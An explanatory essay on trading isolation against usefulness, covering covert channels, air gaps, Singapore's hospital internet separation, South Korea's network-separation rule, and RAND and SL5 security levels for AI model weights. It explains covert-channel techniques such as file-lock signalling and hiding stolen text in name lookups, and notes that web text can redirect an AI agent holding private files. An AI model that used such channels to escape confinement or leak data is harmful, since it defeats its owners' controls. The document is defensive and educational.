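# Isolation and usefulness: securing AI and critical systems without making them unusable

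## What isolation is and why it costs usefulness

In computer security, isolation means restricting what a system can receive from, send to or change in the world outside it. Military networks, stock exchanges and the control systems of nuclear plants rely on some form of it. AI developers also use it to protect trained models from theft and to limit what AI agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line) can do by mistake or under an attacker's influence. A system that exchanges less with the outside world can usually do less for its owner, so most of the engineering work is deciding which exchanges to keep.

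### What a secure system protects

Security has several goals, and isolation serves some better than others. Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* defines secrecy, which most engineers now call confidentiality, as control over who gets to read information. Integrity is control over how information changes and how people use resources, and availability is prompt access to both. Lampson writes that the military cares most about secrecy, ordinary businesses about integrity, and telephone companies about availability.

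Usefulness is therefore part of security. Data on an unplugged computer in a vault is confidential but unavailable. Lampson makes a related point that a rule allowing only authorized employees to see company data also means that those employees must be able to see it. People talk mostly about keeping intruders out, but in practice they focus more on giving authorized people access, because too little access stops work at once, while too much goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack.

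The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's attack surface as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. These points include network ports, USB sockets and forms for uploading files. Isolation removes some of them and restricts others.

Isolation can work at different scales. A sandbox separates one program from the rest of a machine. NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes a tightly controlled environment in which an untrusted application runs with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. An air gap separates whole machines or networks from each other. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as an interface where two systems have no physical connection and data crosses only by hand, under human control. The glossary's example is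 a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another. An air-gapped system can therefore still exchange data with the outside, but only slowly.

A covert channel is a path that carries information although nobody built it for communication. NIST's *covert channel* entry adds that the two parties break the system's security policy without exceeding their access rights, which makes such channels hard to police. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalls encountering one at the research organization MITRE. He had just proved that the core of a new operating system obeyed the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of formal rules that keep secret data from flowing to less secret levels. A colleague then explained that a program with access to secrets could use up the disk quota, and that a program without such access could detect this. Whether the quota was full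 conveyed one bit, and the two programs could repeat the process to send more. The proof did not rule this out because access-control models of that kind do not represent side effects.

### The argument, and how far it holds

The case that isolation must cost usefulness rests on three claims:

- An input that can change what a system does can carry an attack.
- An output that informs anyone can carry a leak.
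- A useful system needs both input and output.

If all of them held without exception, removing every channel would remove the system's usefulness along with the danger. They almost always hold, but the exceptions matter for design.

An input partly determines what the program processing it does next, so an attacker looks for one that makes the program do something its owner did not intend. Lampson observes that systems with many happy users often contain thousands of bugs, because ordinary use reaches very few of a system's possible states, while attackers search for the others. Even a document can contain a program, which Shirey's glossary calls "active content": software bound to the document that runs automatically when somebody opens the file.

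A calculator might accept only two whole numbers of up to eight digits and one of four operations. That allows about 4 × 10^16 different inputs, or 55 bits' worth, but the same short routine handles them all. An attacker can try dividing by zero, but a programmer can read the whole routine in an afternoon and deal with that case. Hardly anything remains to attack, and rejecting all other input makes the calculator no less useful. A word processor has much more to attack, since its files may hold fonts, images and small programs, each with its own code to handle it.

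The danger of an input thus depends on how many different things it can make the system do and how bad the worst of them is. The number of bits in the input is only a rough guide, because even a single bit is dangerous if it opens a sluice gate.

Outputs also differ in how much they leak. The calculator's answer leaks nothing, because it depends only on numbers the user typed in. A leak requires a secret inside the system and a way for it to affect the output. How much a slow leak matters then depends on the size of the secret. Millen points out that a 512-bit encryption key will not stay secret for long even if it leaks at one bit per second. At that rate, the whole key would escape in under nine minutes, while a terabyte of files would take about 250,000 years. Limiting the output rate therefore protects a large secret well but does almost nothing for a small one.

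Some useful systems don't need to both send and receive data. A lottery's random number generator has to send numbers out but needs almost no input once it is running. A recorder that stores logs for a later investigation can go for months without sending anything. Such machines lose little in isolation, but they are unusual and becoming more so. Thermostats and cars once worked without any outside link, but manufacturers have since given many of them internet or Bluetooth connections because owners wanted remote control or updates. Even the lottery machine got its software from somewhere, so an attacker could have reached it before anyone isolated it.

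Isolation reduces usefulness to the extent that the work depends on rich exchange with outsiders. It barely affects a calculator, but it would prevent a person whose job is to open attachments from strangers from doing nearly all of their work. Lampson puts most systems closer to the second case. In his view, keeping everybody out gives the best security, but it also stops the owner from using other people's information and services or offering any, so it suits only a few applications.

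### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a narrower version of the same difficulty. On a shared computer, a customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns, called a service. Even if the service never touches anything else, it can harm the customer in two ways. It may do the job badly, and the customer can then use the wrong results as evidence for a complaint. It may also pass the data to its owner, which the customer will generally never discover. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it can send information only to its caller.

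A simple rule is enough to confine a service, provided that the service also keeps no memory between calls: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." Lampson calls this total isolation and adds that it is "quite impractical". A program on a shared computer depends on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that divides the machine among its users. The program calls the supervisor explicitly to open a file, and implicitly whenever it reads input, the machine moves some of its memory to disk, or its turn on the processor ends. Any of these calls can carry a signal. A program that strictly obeyed the rule could not run in any ordinary sense.

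Lampson sorts the paths by which data can escape into storage channels, legitimate channels and covert channels.

A storage channel can use anything that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file in the owner's directory. A subtler channel uses file locks. Suppose that the system doesn't let one program open a file while another has it open. The service can then send confidential data to an accomplice using three files, without writing the data to any of them. Lampson calls these files data, sendclock and receiveclock. The service opens data to signal a one, or leaves it closed for a zero, and then opens sendclock to show that the bit is ready. The accomplice tries to open data, records a one if the attempt fails or a zero if it succeeds, and opens receiveclock to acknowledge the bit. Both close their clock files and start on the next bit.

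Legitimate channels are outputs that the service must produce for its owner, and Lampson's example is the bill. The owner has to receive a copy, and the service can encode information in the amount. A strict format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Eliminating it takes more drastic measures, because any bill has to give the owner some information.

Covert channels, in Lampson's original, narrow sense, are effects that nobody intended as communication. The service can signal to an accomplice by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use while the accomplice watches how fast the machine responds. Other users add noise, but error-correcting codes can still get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect is not exactly zero.

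Millen explains that specialists now count storage channels as well as timing channels as covert channels, and treat abuse of a legitimate output as information hiding. In NIST's *covert timing channel* entry, which closely follows Lampson's example, one party changes its use of a resource and another observes the effect on response time.

Lampson thought that confinement was possible in principle. The supervisor can prevent leaks through file locks by giving a reader its own copy of a file when another program wants to write to it. For bills and system load, he proposed that the customer determine everything the service feeds into the channel. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the supervisor would hold the program's visible behaviour to an agreed pattern, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. He admitted that this could be inefficient.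 If the customer will tolerate some leakage, it is more efficient to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

Later engineers took the easier course. Millen describes a system that adds an adjustable delay, in milliseconds, to every request a program makes to the operating system. An administrator can lengthen the delay to reduce the leak as much as desired, but this makes every user wait longer.

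Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every covert channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so an owner can never be sure that a list of closed channels is complete. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes these channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so they are not faults that a patch would fix. But they are awkward to exploit. An attacker needs a hostile program inside, a cooperating receiver outside and plenty of time, and must avoid setting off an alarm. The only evidence Millen gives that anyone has really tried is a one-word answer, "Yes", from the cryptographer Bob Morris at a workshop. For most owners, the ordinary channels they opened on purpose deserve attention first.

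### From an open system to an air gap

Owners usually close a system by degrees, and each step takes away something different. A remaining connection is a link the owner leaves open because the work cannot go on without it.

| Step | What still passes | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Any traffic, started from either side | Nothing |
| Filtered | Traffic that the firewall's rules permit | Access from outside, such as logging in from home |
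| Allow-listed | Traffic with destinations on a list | Anything that nobody foresaw |
| One-way | Data in a single direction | Replies |
| Disconnected | Data on carried media | Speed, including automatic updates |

Lampson's example of a filter is a firewall that lets office machines reach the web but blocks every other internet service and all connections from outside. People in the office barely notice it. But a hostile web page can still get in, and a hostile program can still hide stolen data in an ordinary web request, so this kind of filter does little to stop egress, the engineering term for data leaving a protected system.

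An allow-list blocks everything by default except the destinations or actions on it. If an administrator forgets to permit a site that users need, somebody complains the same day, whereas probably nobody notices when a block-list omits a dangerous one. That makes the allow-list safer, but it also makes it less restrictive over time, since users ask for additions and hardly ever for removals.

A one-way gateway is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. Loading a web page, logging in and querying a database all fail across it, because each needs a request and a reply. Files can still be copied, but the sender never learns whether they arrived. Designers can let short acknowledgements travel back, but the timing of the acknowledgements then becomes a covert channel. Millen mentions one compromise, the NRL Data Pump, which delivers data reliably from a less secret system to a more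 secret one and adds random delays to the acknowledgements to obscure any message hidden in their timing.

Disconnection removes the network, so every transfer takes staff time. Staff must fetch software updates elsewhere, check them and carry them in. If they fall behind, the machines inside keep known security holes, and an intruder who gets in may spread faster than on a well-maintained open network. Malicious programs can also enter on removable drives, which is how Stuxnet and Agent.BTZ reached air-gapped systems. Researchers have also sent data out of disconnected computers by sound, heat and radio, though these methods work only if the attacker has already infected the machine.

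The steps are therefore only roughly in order of safety. A machine behind a gateway that only sends data out may be harder to attack than an air-gapped one whose staff plug in USB drives every week, because malware can get in on a drive but not through the gateway.

### Which way the data should flow

Whether a one-way link protects anything depends on which way it points, and confidentiality and integrity call for opposite directions.

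A network that holds state secrets must above all keep them from leaking. Its owners can let in unclassified reports, maps and news with fairly light checks, but they must strictly review anything that goes out. A power plant's controller needs the opposite arrangement. Its temperature and pressure readings are seldom very secret, and engineers elsewhere want them for maintenance and planning, so the plant can send data out freely. It must examine whatever comes in, because a command from outside could damage equipment or hurt someone.

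Each arrangement still leaves a risk. The secret network can import a malicious file that corrupts or erases its data, even if the file cannot send anything back to whoever wrote it. The plant may leak production figures. Owners accept these risks because, in each setting, they are smaller than the risks the arrangement blocks, and because the system keeps much of its usefulness. Analysts in the secret network can still read the news, and the plant's engineers can still see how the turbines are running.

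Even a well-chosen direction for information flow is hard to keep safe, as installing new software shows. On a computer that handles several levels of secrecy, a hostile program introduced at a low level can usually run at higher levels too. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* considers a rule that would let programs run only at the level where they were installed. The rule would make the attack harder, but it would make installing legitimate software inconvenient for the same reason.

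Controlling the direction of data flow helps least when a system has secrets to keep, acts on what it reads, and must answer the people it deals with. An example is an AI agent that browses the web while holding someone's private files. Text on a page it reads can change what it does, and a message it sends can leak the files.

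## Finding out what a system loses when it is cut off

Owners rarely know everything their systems exchange with the outside world. They remember the data a system works on and the results it delivers, because people ask for those every day, but nobody thinks about the background exchanges until they stop. An owner who lists these before cutting the network can arrange substitutes. Singapore's public hospitals cut the network first in 2018 and learned from complaints which exchanges they had lost.

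### Making the list

What a system loses when it is cut off depends on where the owner draws the boundary. A pump controller that exchanges data only with sensors in the same building loses nothing if the boundary surrounds the building, but it loses its sensor readings if the boundary surrounds only the controller. The owner therefore starts by listing the machines inside the boundary, then records the traffic that crosses it, checks configuration files for the addresses that programs contact, and asks the people who use and repair the system what they do when something unusual happens. The files and interviews are needed because a month of recorded traffic can miss a licence that renews once a year or a supplier who logs in only when a pump fails.

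The flows that people forget mostly support the work without being part of it:

- Software updates repair faults and known security holes.
- Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries and build into their own programs.
- Name lookup turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address that a network needs.
- Machines correct their clocks by asking a time server.
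- Many organizations check passwords on a central login server, and a machine that can't reach it may lock everybody out.
- Some commercial programs contact their maker at intervals to confirm a licence, and stop working if they get no reply.
- Machines send logs, the records of what happened on them, to a central store where security staff look for intruders.
- Suppliers connect from their own offices to diagnose and repair equipment.

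Some losses appear only long after a system is cut off. A typical quartz clock drifts by up to about 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. Kerberos, a widely used login system, by default rejects a request when two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes. If two isolated machines drift in opposite directions at that rate, their clocks move apart by about 3.5 seconds a day and reach the limit after roughly 87 days. Logins then begin to fail, and few people will connect the failures to the disconnection. Unplugging the network cable for an afternoon is a useful test, but it is too short to reveal this problem.

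The owner can record each flow's direction, how often it occurs and how long work can continue without it, then sort the flows into three groups. Lost flows are those the owner gives up. Flows are replaceable by a local copy if a machine inside the boundary can do what an outside one did. Indispensable flows still require something to cross the boundary, over a remaining connection or on physically carried media.

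A local copy usually needs refreshing, so it replaces a constant connection with an occasional one. For example, a copy of a package registry made in March lacks a security fix published in April. Each refresh can also let in hostile code, so how often staff refresh the copy affects security as well as convenience.

### A water plant, a model and a coding agent

The table applies this to three systems. The first is the controller of a water plant with operators on site. The boundary encloses the controller, its sensors and pumps, and the operators' screens. The second is a model-serving cluster, a group of machines that hold a trained AI model and answer customers' requests. The third is a coding agent, which writes and runs programs in a sandbox.

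| Flow | Water plant controller | Model-serving cluster | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to work on | Local copy: operators enter targets on site | Indispensable: customers' requests | Indispensable: the task. Local copy: the existing code |
| Results | Indispensable: water-quality records | Indispensable: answers | Indispensable: proposed changes |
| Reference material | Local copy: manuals | Not needed | Local copy: documentation. Lost: open web search |
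| Software updates | Local copy, tested first | Local copy, tested first | Local copy: a fresh sandbox |
| Packages | Not needed | Local copy | Local copy. Lost: packages nobody foresaw |
| Name lookup | Local copy | Local copy | Local copy |
| Clock | Local copy | Local copy | Local copy |
| Login | Local copy | Local copy for staff | Lost: the developer's own accounts |
| Licences | Local copy | Local copy | Local copy |
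| Logs | Indispensable | Indispensable | Indispensable |
| Remote repair | Lost | Lost for suppliers | Not needed: the owner replaces the sandbox |

These marks are judgements about typical cases and would differ at other sites. An unstaffed pumping station, for instance, can't give up remote control because nobody is there to turn the valve.

The water plant comes closest to working alone. Its sensors and pumps are inside the boundary, so water keeps flowing when the outside link goes down. But head office can no longer monitor the plant and the supplier can't repair faults remotely, so a fault at night may mean waiting for somebody to drive over. Some data also still crosses the boundary. A controls engineer writing in Communications of the ACM calls it a myth that operators can truly isolate such systems from the outside world. OPSWAT, which sells scanners for removable media, says in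 a statement carried by SecurityBrief Australia that air-gapped sites typically use portable media to bring in patches and take out logs. The plant's clock may also rely on a satellite receiver to stay accurate, and an attacker could forge the radio signals it takes in. That input is narrow, though, and the plant can compare it with a second clock.

A model-serving cluster can't be air-gapped and remain useful, because it has to receive customers' requests and return the model's answers. But almost all of its other outside connections can be removed or replaced with something internal. The machine running the model doesn't need to download packages from the internet or look up the addresses of unknown hosts to answer a question. Engineers can assemble the software elsewhere and bring in the finished version. The service can also check customers' passwords on a separate machine before a request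 reaches the cluster. Besides the answers, the cluster still has to send out the usage records that the company needs for billing and for spotting abuse.

The coding agent's list is the hardest to complete in advance because agents, like programmers, often discover halfway through a task that they need a particular package or page of documentation. A local registry covers the common packages, but when an unusual one is missing, the agent has to write the code itself, work around the gap or stop and ask. The agent may also depend on a data flow that the table leaves out. If the model runs on its developer's servers and only the tools run in the sandbox, everything the model needs to read must go to those servers.

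An owner might leave a small flow such as name lookup open because it looks harmless. To look up a site's address, a machine sends out the site's name. A hostile program can put stolen text into that name, as in "password123.attacker.example", and the attacker who runs the server for attacker.example can read it even if the program never connects to the attacker's site. A local lookup service prevents this only if it answers from its own list and doesn't pass unknown names on to the internet.

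### The cost of a second network

A list of flows leaves out the cost of the machines and people that replace them. This cost was Microsoft's main argument in 2017 against the wider network separation that governments were considering. An air gap requires a new network with its own servers, routers, switches and management tools. The owner has to build it for the highest foreseeable demand, and most of that capacity sits idle.

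An isolated system can leave much of its capacity idle when its work comes in bursts, because it must own enough servers for its busiest period. Suppose a tax office needs 100 servers for two weeks a year and 20 for the other fifty. If it buys all 100, it uses about 23% of their capacity over the year. With a connection to a cloud provider, it could own 20 servers and rent the other 80 for the two busy weeks.

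Microsoft also complains that separation creates extra work. Nobody can maintain the software from a remote central hub, and physical maintenance takes longer. Officials have to switch their attention and move files between separated and unseparated devices, which is "time consuming at best and confusing at worst". The company also argues that separation can weaken security. Besides delaying patches, it keeps out newer defences, and staff may neglect basic precautions because they trust the gap too much, or use private email to get around it.

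Microsoft sells cloud services, so it gains when governments decide against separate networks, and it gave no figures for any of these drawbacks. Its point about idle capacity is partly an argument for renting servers rather than owning them, since an agency that keeps its own servers on an ordinary connected network has idle machines too. Its argument about labour depends less on its business, and the experience of hospitals in Singapore supports it. Microsoft accepted that separation is justified for classified military networks and nuclear power plants, where a break-in could do enough harm to outweigh the drawbacks. It objected to extending the practice to offices whose work is dealing with the public.

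### Singapore's hospitals

Singapore's plan to take public servants' work computers off the internet was public by June 2016, when the technology site Techgoondu (2016) called it puzzling. The separation cut off the computers that held government files. Officials could still go online with their own devices or ones that their agency issued, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Cuts Off Internet Access For Public Healthcare Workers*.

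Singapore's public hospitals stayed connected to the web until the summer of 2018, when attackers copied the personal data of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, one of the country's three public healthcare groups. They also took the outpatient prescription details of 160,000 people, including the prime minister. Staff tightened security but then detected more malicious activity, so on 19 July officials decided to cut SingHealth's computers off from the web to reduce the risk of further intrusion and theft (Ministry of Health, *Cyberattack on SingHealth's IT System*). The ministry's *Temporary Internet Surfacing Separation Implemented At All Public Healthcare Clusters* (2018) announced that the other two groups had done the same by 23 July and warned of some inconvenience to patients and staff.

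The hospitals then found out which tasks had depended on the internet. Human Resources Online reported that families had to register deaths at police stations, and that SingHealth asked new parents to register births directly with the immigration authority. Staff had to go to a shared workstation with internet access to check a patient's insurance on admission. Cashless payments were disrupted at another hospital group until technicians fixed them, and the group stationed IT staff at each of its institutions to deal with other problems.

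Some of the effects were clinical. In January 2019 the health minister, Gan Kim Yong, told parliament that separation had caused difficulties in emergency care, in the tools that help doctors decide on prescriptions and treatments, and in booking appointments (*Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack*, 2019). It had also delayed the handling of patients and office work, and had affected research and teaching. His main example was stroke, which has to be diagnosed quickly. Some hospitals had no specialist neurologists of their own and consulted the National Neuroscience Institute by internet video when they suspected a stroke, but separation interfered with the video software. The remedy was a leased line, a private circuit that carried the video without reopening the web to the hospitals' other computers.

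The hospitals could have planned that from an inventory, but they had to work it out while treating patients. An emergency leaves little time to make an inventory, and the minister defended the disconnection as a necessary precaution while suspicious activity continued.

The separation slowed hospitals down, but it is unclear whether by minutes or hours, or how much harm it did. The ministry's chief data adviser, James Yip, told the official inquiry about the difficulties of separation, according to *Internet separation has lengthened waiting times for patients* (2018), an anonymous repost of a press report. The minister confirmed that there were delays but gave no figures for waiting times, missed appointments or medical outcomes.

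The benefit is just as hard to measure. PYMNTS reported that Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean said hospitals could and should have had the same separation as the rest of the public sector, and that it would have disrupted the attack. This is plausible, since the response included blocking connections from infected machines to servers that the attackers were thought to control. But the minister's account to parliament also included weak passwords, badly secured servers and staff who failed to report warning signs. Fixing those problems might also have stopped the attackers, with less disruption for patients.

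By January 2019 the ministry wanted a long-term solution, partly because it planned to offer more care over the internet. It had been experimenting with a "virtual browser" since before the attack. With this method, a closely watched server opens each web page and sends the clinician's computer only a picture of it, so any program hidden in the page stays on the server. The minister compared this to opening a letter in a decontamination room and showing the recipient a photograph of it. He said it would greatly reduce the attack surface but not eliminate the risk.

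The pilot of the virtual browser was to start in early 2019 and last about six months, with frontline pharmacists and emergency doctors among the participants. Everyone else's work computers would stay cut off from the internet. If the pilot worked, the ministry intended to divide staff by what their jobs required, putting the most effort into the few people for whom switching machines is dangerous and accepting the inconvenience for the rest. Clinicians who must look up an obscure toxin while reading a patient's record would get the virtual browser on the same machine. Most staff would keep a separate device for the internet, and some administrative staff would have no internet access.

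### South Korea's banks

In 2013 a cyberattack halted operations at three large South Korean banks, and since September of that year the law has required the country's financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, according to The Korea Times (2024). The rule gives attackers fewer ways to reach customers' financial records. It also blocks cloud software and most generative AI services, because both run on a supplier's machines and reach users over the internet.

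Access Partnership's *The Network Separation Rule in South Korea* (2024) gives the most detailed version of the industry's complaint. The Asia Cloud Computing Association, whose members have an interest in selling cloud services, issued the report. According to the report, firms buy two sets of routers, servers and software licences. Ready-made programs for tasks such as managing customer relations often don't fit a divided network, so firms pay for custom ones. Employees lose time and make mistakes as they switch between networks, and remote working makes this worse.

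The report has plenty of figures, but none of them measures the cost of separation:

- It cites an estimate by the accounting firm KPMG that moving to the cloud could save organizations 10 to 20% of their annual IT budget. That is a general estimate and does not concern Korean banks.
- A projected gain of 281 trillion won a year by 2030 covers the digital transformation of the entire economy.
- South Korea spent 0.29% of its GDP on cloud services in 2023, against 0.8% in Singapore and New Zealand. But Australia and Japan spent between 0.3 and 0.5%, so the Korean figure is only just below the bottom of their range.

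Korean financial firms also faced other obstacles to using the cloud, including a physical inspection of the provider's facilities before each new use, so these numbers don't show how much the separation rule contributed.

The regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), accepted the complaint without measuring the loss either. *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) describes separation as a reported source of inefficiency and an obstacle to research, and sets out a plan to relax it gradually. The FSC used a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that grants supervised exemptions from a rule and is unrelated to software sandboxes. Firms could apply to use generative AI, and could use cloud software for more kinds of work than before, if they first put extra security measures in place. Eventually, the FSC wanted to let firms choose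 their own protections and to penalize them heavily for failures.

By January 2026, 32 firms had received exemptions to run 85 cloud programs, according to the FSC's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026). The FSC judged this record stable enough to make the exemption permanent, and since 20 April 2026 firms have been able to use cloud software for office work without individual approval. Under the conditions in *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026), the Financial Security Institute, an industry body, must screen each program beforehand, and firms must control which devices can reach it and review their compliance every six months. The exemption doesn't cover personal identification or credit information. The FSC expects lower costs and easier cooperation between offices.

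### When separation keeps out the defenders' tools

The case for relaxing the rule changed in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find software vulnerabilities and plan a route into a system. Korean officials began to worry that attackers could use such models while banks could not. *해커는 쓰고 금융사는 못 쓰는 최신 AI… ‘망분리’ 빗장 푼다* (서, 2026) quotes an FSC official as saying that an AI system that detects attacks needs access records and signs of unusual behaviour, which a bank can't easily send to an outside service under a rule that restricts outside communication. Logs are one of the flows that owners tend to forget, and the need to send them out had become a main reason to change the law.

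In May the regulator offered a one-year exemption for security work only, as it explained in *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026). Firms could use advanced AI models to look for weaknesses in their own systems if they added other safeguards and reported what they learned. Applicants needed at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 regular staff, and only 49 firms were large enough. The Investor reported that ten institutions, including major banks, brokerages and insurers, received the exemption.

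The regulator was pleased with the first results. It found that the models could examine millions of lines of source code within hours, whatever the skill of the staff using them, as 도 (2026) reports in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*. A human team would need far longer just to read that much code, but a bank can't judge from speed alone how many of the reported flaws are real, or how many it can repair before somebody exploits them. The FSC's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026) describes the second round, for which the regulator lowered the size requirements and admitted electronic payment firms. These changes raised the number of eligible companies to 75, of which the regulator planned to select 15.

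Fewer firms applied for the exemption than the complaints might suggest. The lawmaker Park Min-kyu told a parliamentary hearing on 8 October that only 20 of the original 49 had done so (도, 2026, *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진*). He blamed the one-year limit and the lack of any provision for renewal, since a firm might build an expensive system and then have to switch it off. He also said savings banks have about six security employees on average. A small bank may therefore be unable to use an exemption safely even if the regulator grants one.

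By then, both sides of the argument could cite a series of break-ins in the financial industry. 서 reports that the weak points were mostly at the edges, in a lookup service for loan agents and a mobile system for employees, and that the core transaction systems were less affected. Supporters of separation can argue that attackers targeted the parts that firms had connected, while critics can argue that customers' data leaked anyway, because modern banking needs so many connections that a closed core no longer protects everything of value. It is unclear from the reports which explanation is right, but they do suggest that a bank should inspect the small services it has opened at least as carefully as its closed network.

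Relaxing the rule also adds new routes to sensitive data, so the regulator limited its first tests to security tools. Kwak Jin, a professor of cybersecurity at Ajou University, told the same newspaper that if separation ended, firms would still need to detect abnormal access in real time and analyse their vulnerabilities automatically.

In November the FSC announced a task force on lifting the rule completely for firms with strong AI and security skills, with a staged plan due in the first quarter of 2027. HeadTopics' *금융위, AI 기반 보안체계 혁신 발표…망분리 규제 전면 해제 추진* reports that the FSC would demand much stricter safeguards than in the earlier tests, and that it also ordered an inspection of the outside connections of about 580 firms. *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026) reports that the FSC repeated the aim on 1 December, together with wider exceptions for trying out new technology. At the end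 of 2026 the rule therefore still applied to most financial firms, with a permanent exception for office software and a temporary one for security work.

### Grading the data in South Korea's government

Government offices have their own separation policy, which the National Intelligence Service runs. Son, a reporter at Digital Today, writes that agencies used a uniform form of separation for 19 years. Under its replacement, the National Network Security Framework (N2SF), agencies grade their information as confidential, sensitive or open, and protect each grade differently. Open information can go to AI and cloud services, while the other two grades get strict access controls and measures against leaks. Agencies can keep the networks they have already separated, but they redesign the protection around how important the data is.

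The framework is official policy, but few agencies have adopted it. The government issued guidelines in 2025 and added them to its basic cybersecurity rules on 1 May 2026, as 박 (2026) reports in *AI 활용 넓히고 보안은 강화…N2SF 전환 속도내야*. It set no deadline because agencies differ in their contracts, their budgets and the age of their equipment. The year's budget for pilot projects was about 5.5 billion won, which experts considered too small to produce a complete working example. In June the Korea Internet & Security Agency chose six groups of public bodies and security firms to try the framework, according to SBS Star's *Public Sector Network Security Paradigm Shifts* (2026).

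A survey at a security conference in September gives a rough idea of progress. The security company SGA Solutions, which takes part in three of those six projects and sells products for the transition, analysed the answers of 59 people from the public sector. 이 (2026) reports in *SGA솔루션즈, 공공 N2SF 전환 현황 분석* that 79.7% said their organization had no concrete plan or was still gathering information. People who attend such a conference are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the share across government could be higher.

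54.2% of respondents said the greatest difficulty was grading the information and setting rules for the network, and 35.6% said it was deciding how far to apply the framework and planning the change. Agencies had avoided much of this work under uniform separation. Every document on the closed network stayed there, so a clerk didn't need to judge whether it was too sensitive for an outside service to read.

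## Deciding how much isolation an AI developer needs

An AI developer has far fewer things to protect than South Korea's agencies, which have thousands of documents to grade, but some of the developer's are very expensive to make. The most obvious target is the weights of its best model, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, explains why someone would steal a model's weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can also ignore the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

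The weights fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and is easier to notice or prevent than copying a document. How much isolation they need depends first on who might try to steal them.

### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their skill, time, money and existing access, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at SL3 should withstand the third class and everyone weaker.

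| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
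| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing the building by force. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. A defence against an attack belongs at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the attacks were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company worried only about criminals can leave out the defences against those eight.

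At SL1, a developer has only the protections of an average technology company. From SL3 up, RAND wants people and programs to use the weights through copy-resistant interfaces. Such an interface might let a researcher question the model or start a training run, but offer no command for downloading the full weights. This removes little function, because most work with a model doesn't require free access to all its weights. To defend against the most capable states, RAND recommends completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data can leave, and these measures do change how people work.

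RAND warned in 2024 that adequate security would take investment well beyond what companies seemed likely to make, and that this investment had to start at once. It was more confident in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which concludes that SL5 facilities that only run trained models can be built today with proven technology. The report's design uses one-way gateways, strict partitions and mathematical proofs that critical components do what they should. But the software is fixed, connections are few and hardly anyone can enter, so RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Its proposed next step is detailed design and prototypes, so nobody has yet shown how well such a facility works.

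The right level can also change while a company is still building. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 work, argues for a national effort to reach SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly dangerous. A developer that plans only for what criminal groups can do today may face groups next year with abilities that only states used to have.

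### Working under the SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the top level, SL5, into draft requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The first version appeared in March 2026, and an online edition (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026), updated on 4 June, has 43 controls. Most concern things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

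Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Strict isolation therefore looks cheaper for this company than for most developers today, because it loses no customers by disconnecting a model it doesn't sell.

The standard has two layers. The outer one is a network for developing, training and using models inside the company, with no connection to any outside network. It can join several sites over encrypted links, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

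This network contains enclaves, smaller areas for machines that work directly with the weights. Training, fine-tuning and answering questions with the model all happen there, as does interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, so that any later change to the code can be detected. At least two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

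The rule on signed code prevents interpretability researchers from working as they often do, which is to write a few lines, look at the result, change a line and run the program again. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, so every change has to be tested and signed. If testing and signing took half a day per change, twenty attempts that once filled an afternoon would take ten working days.

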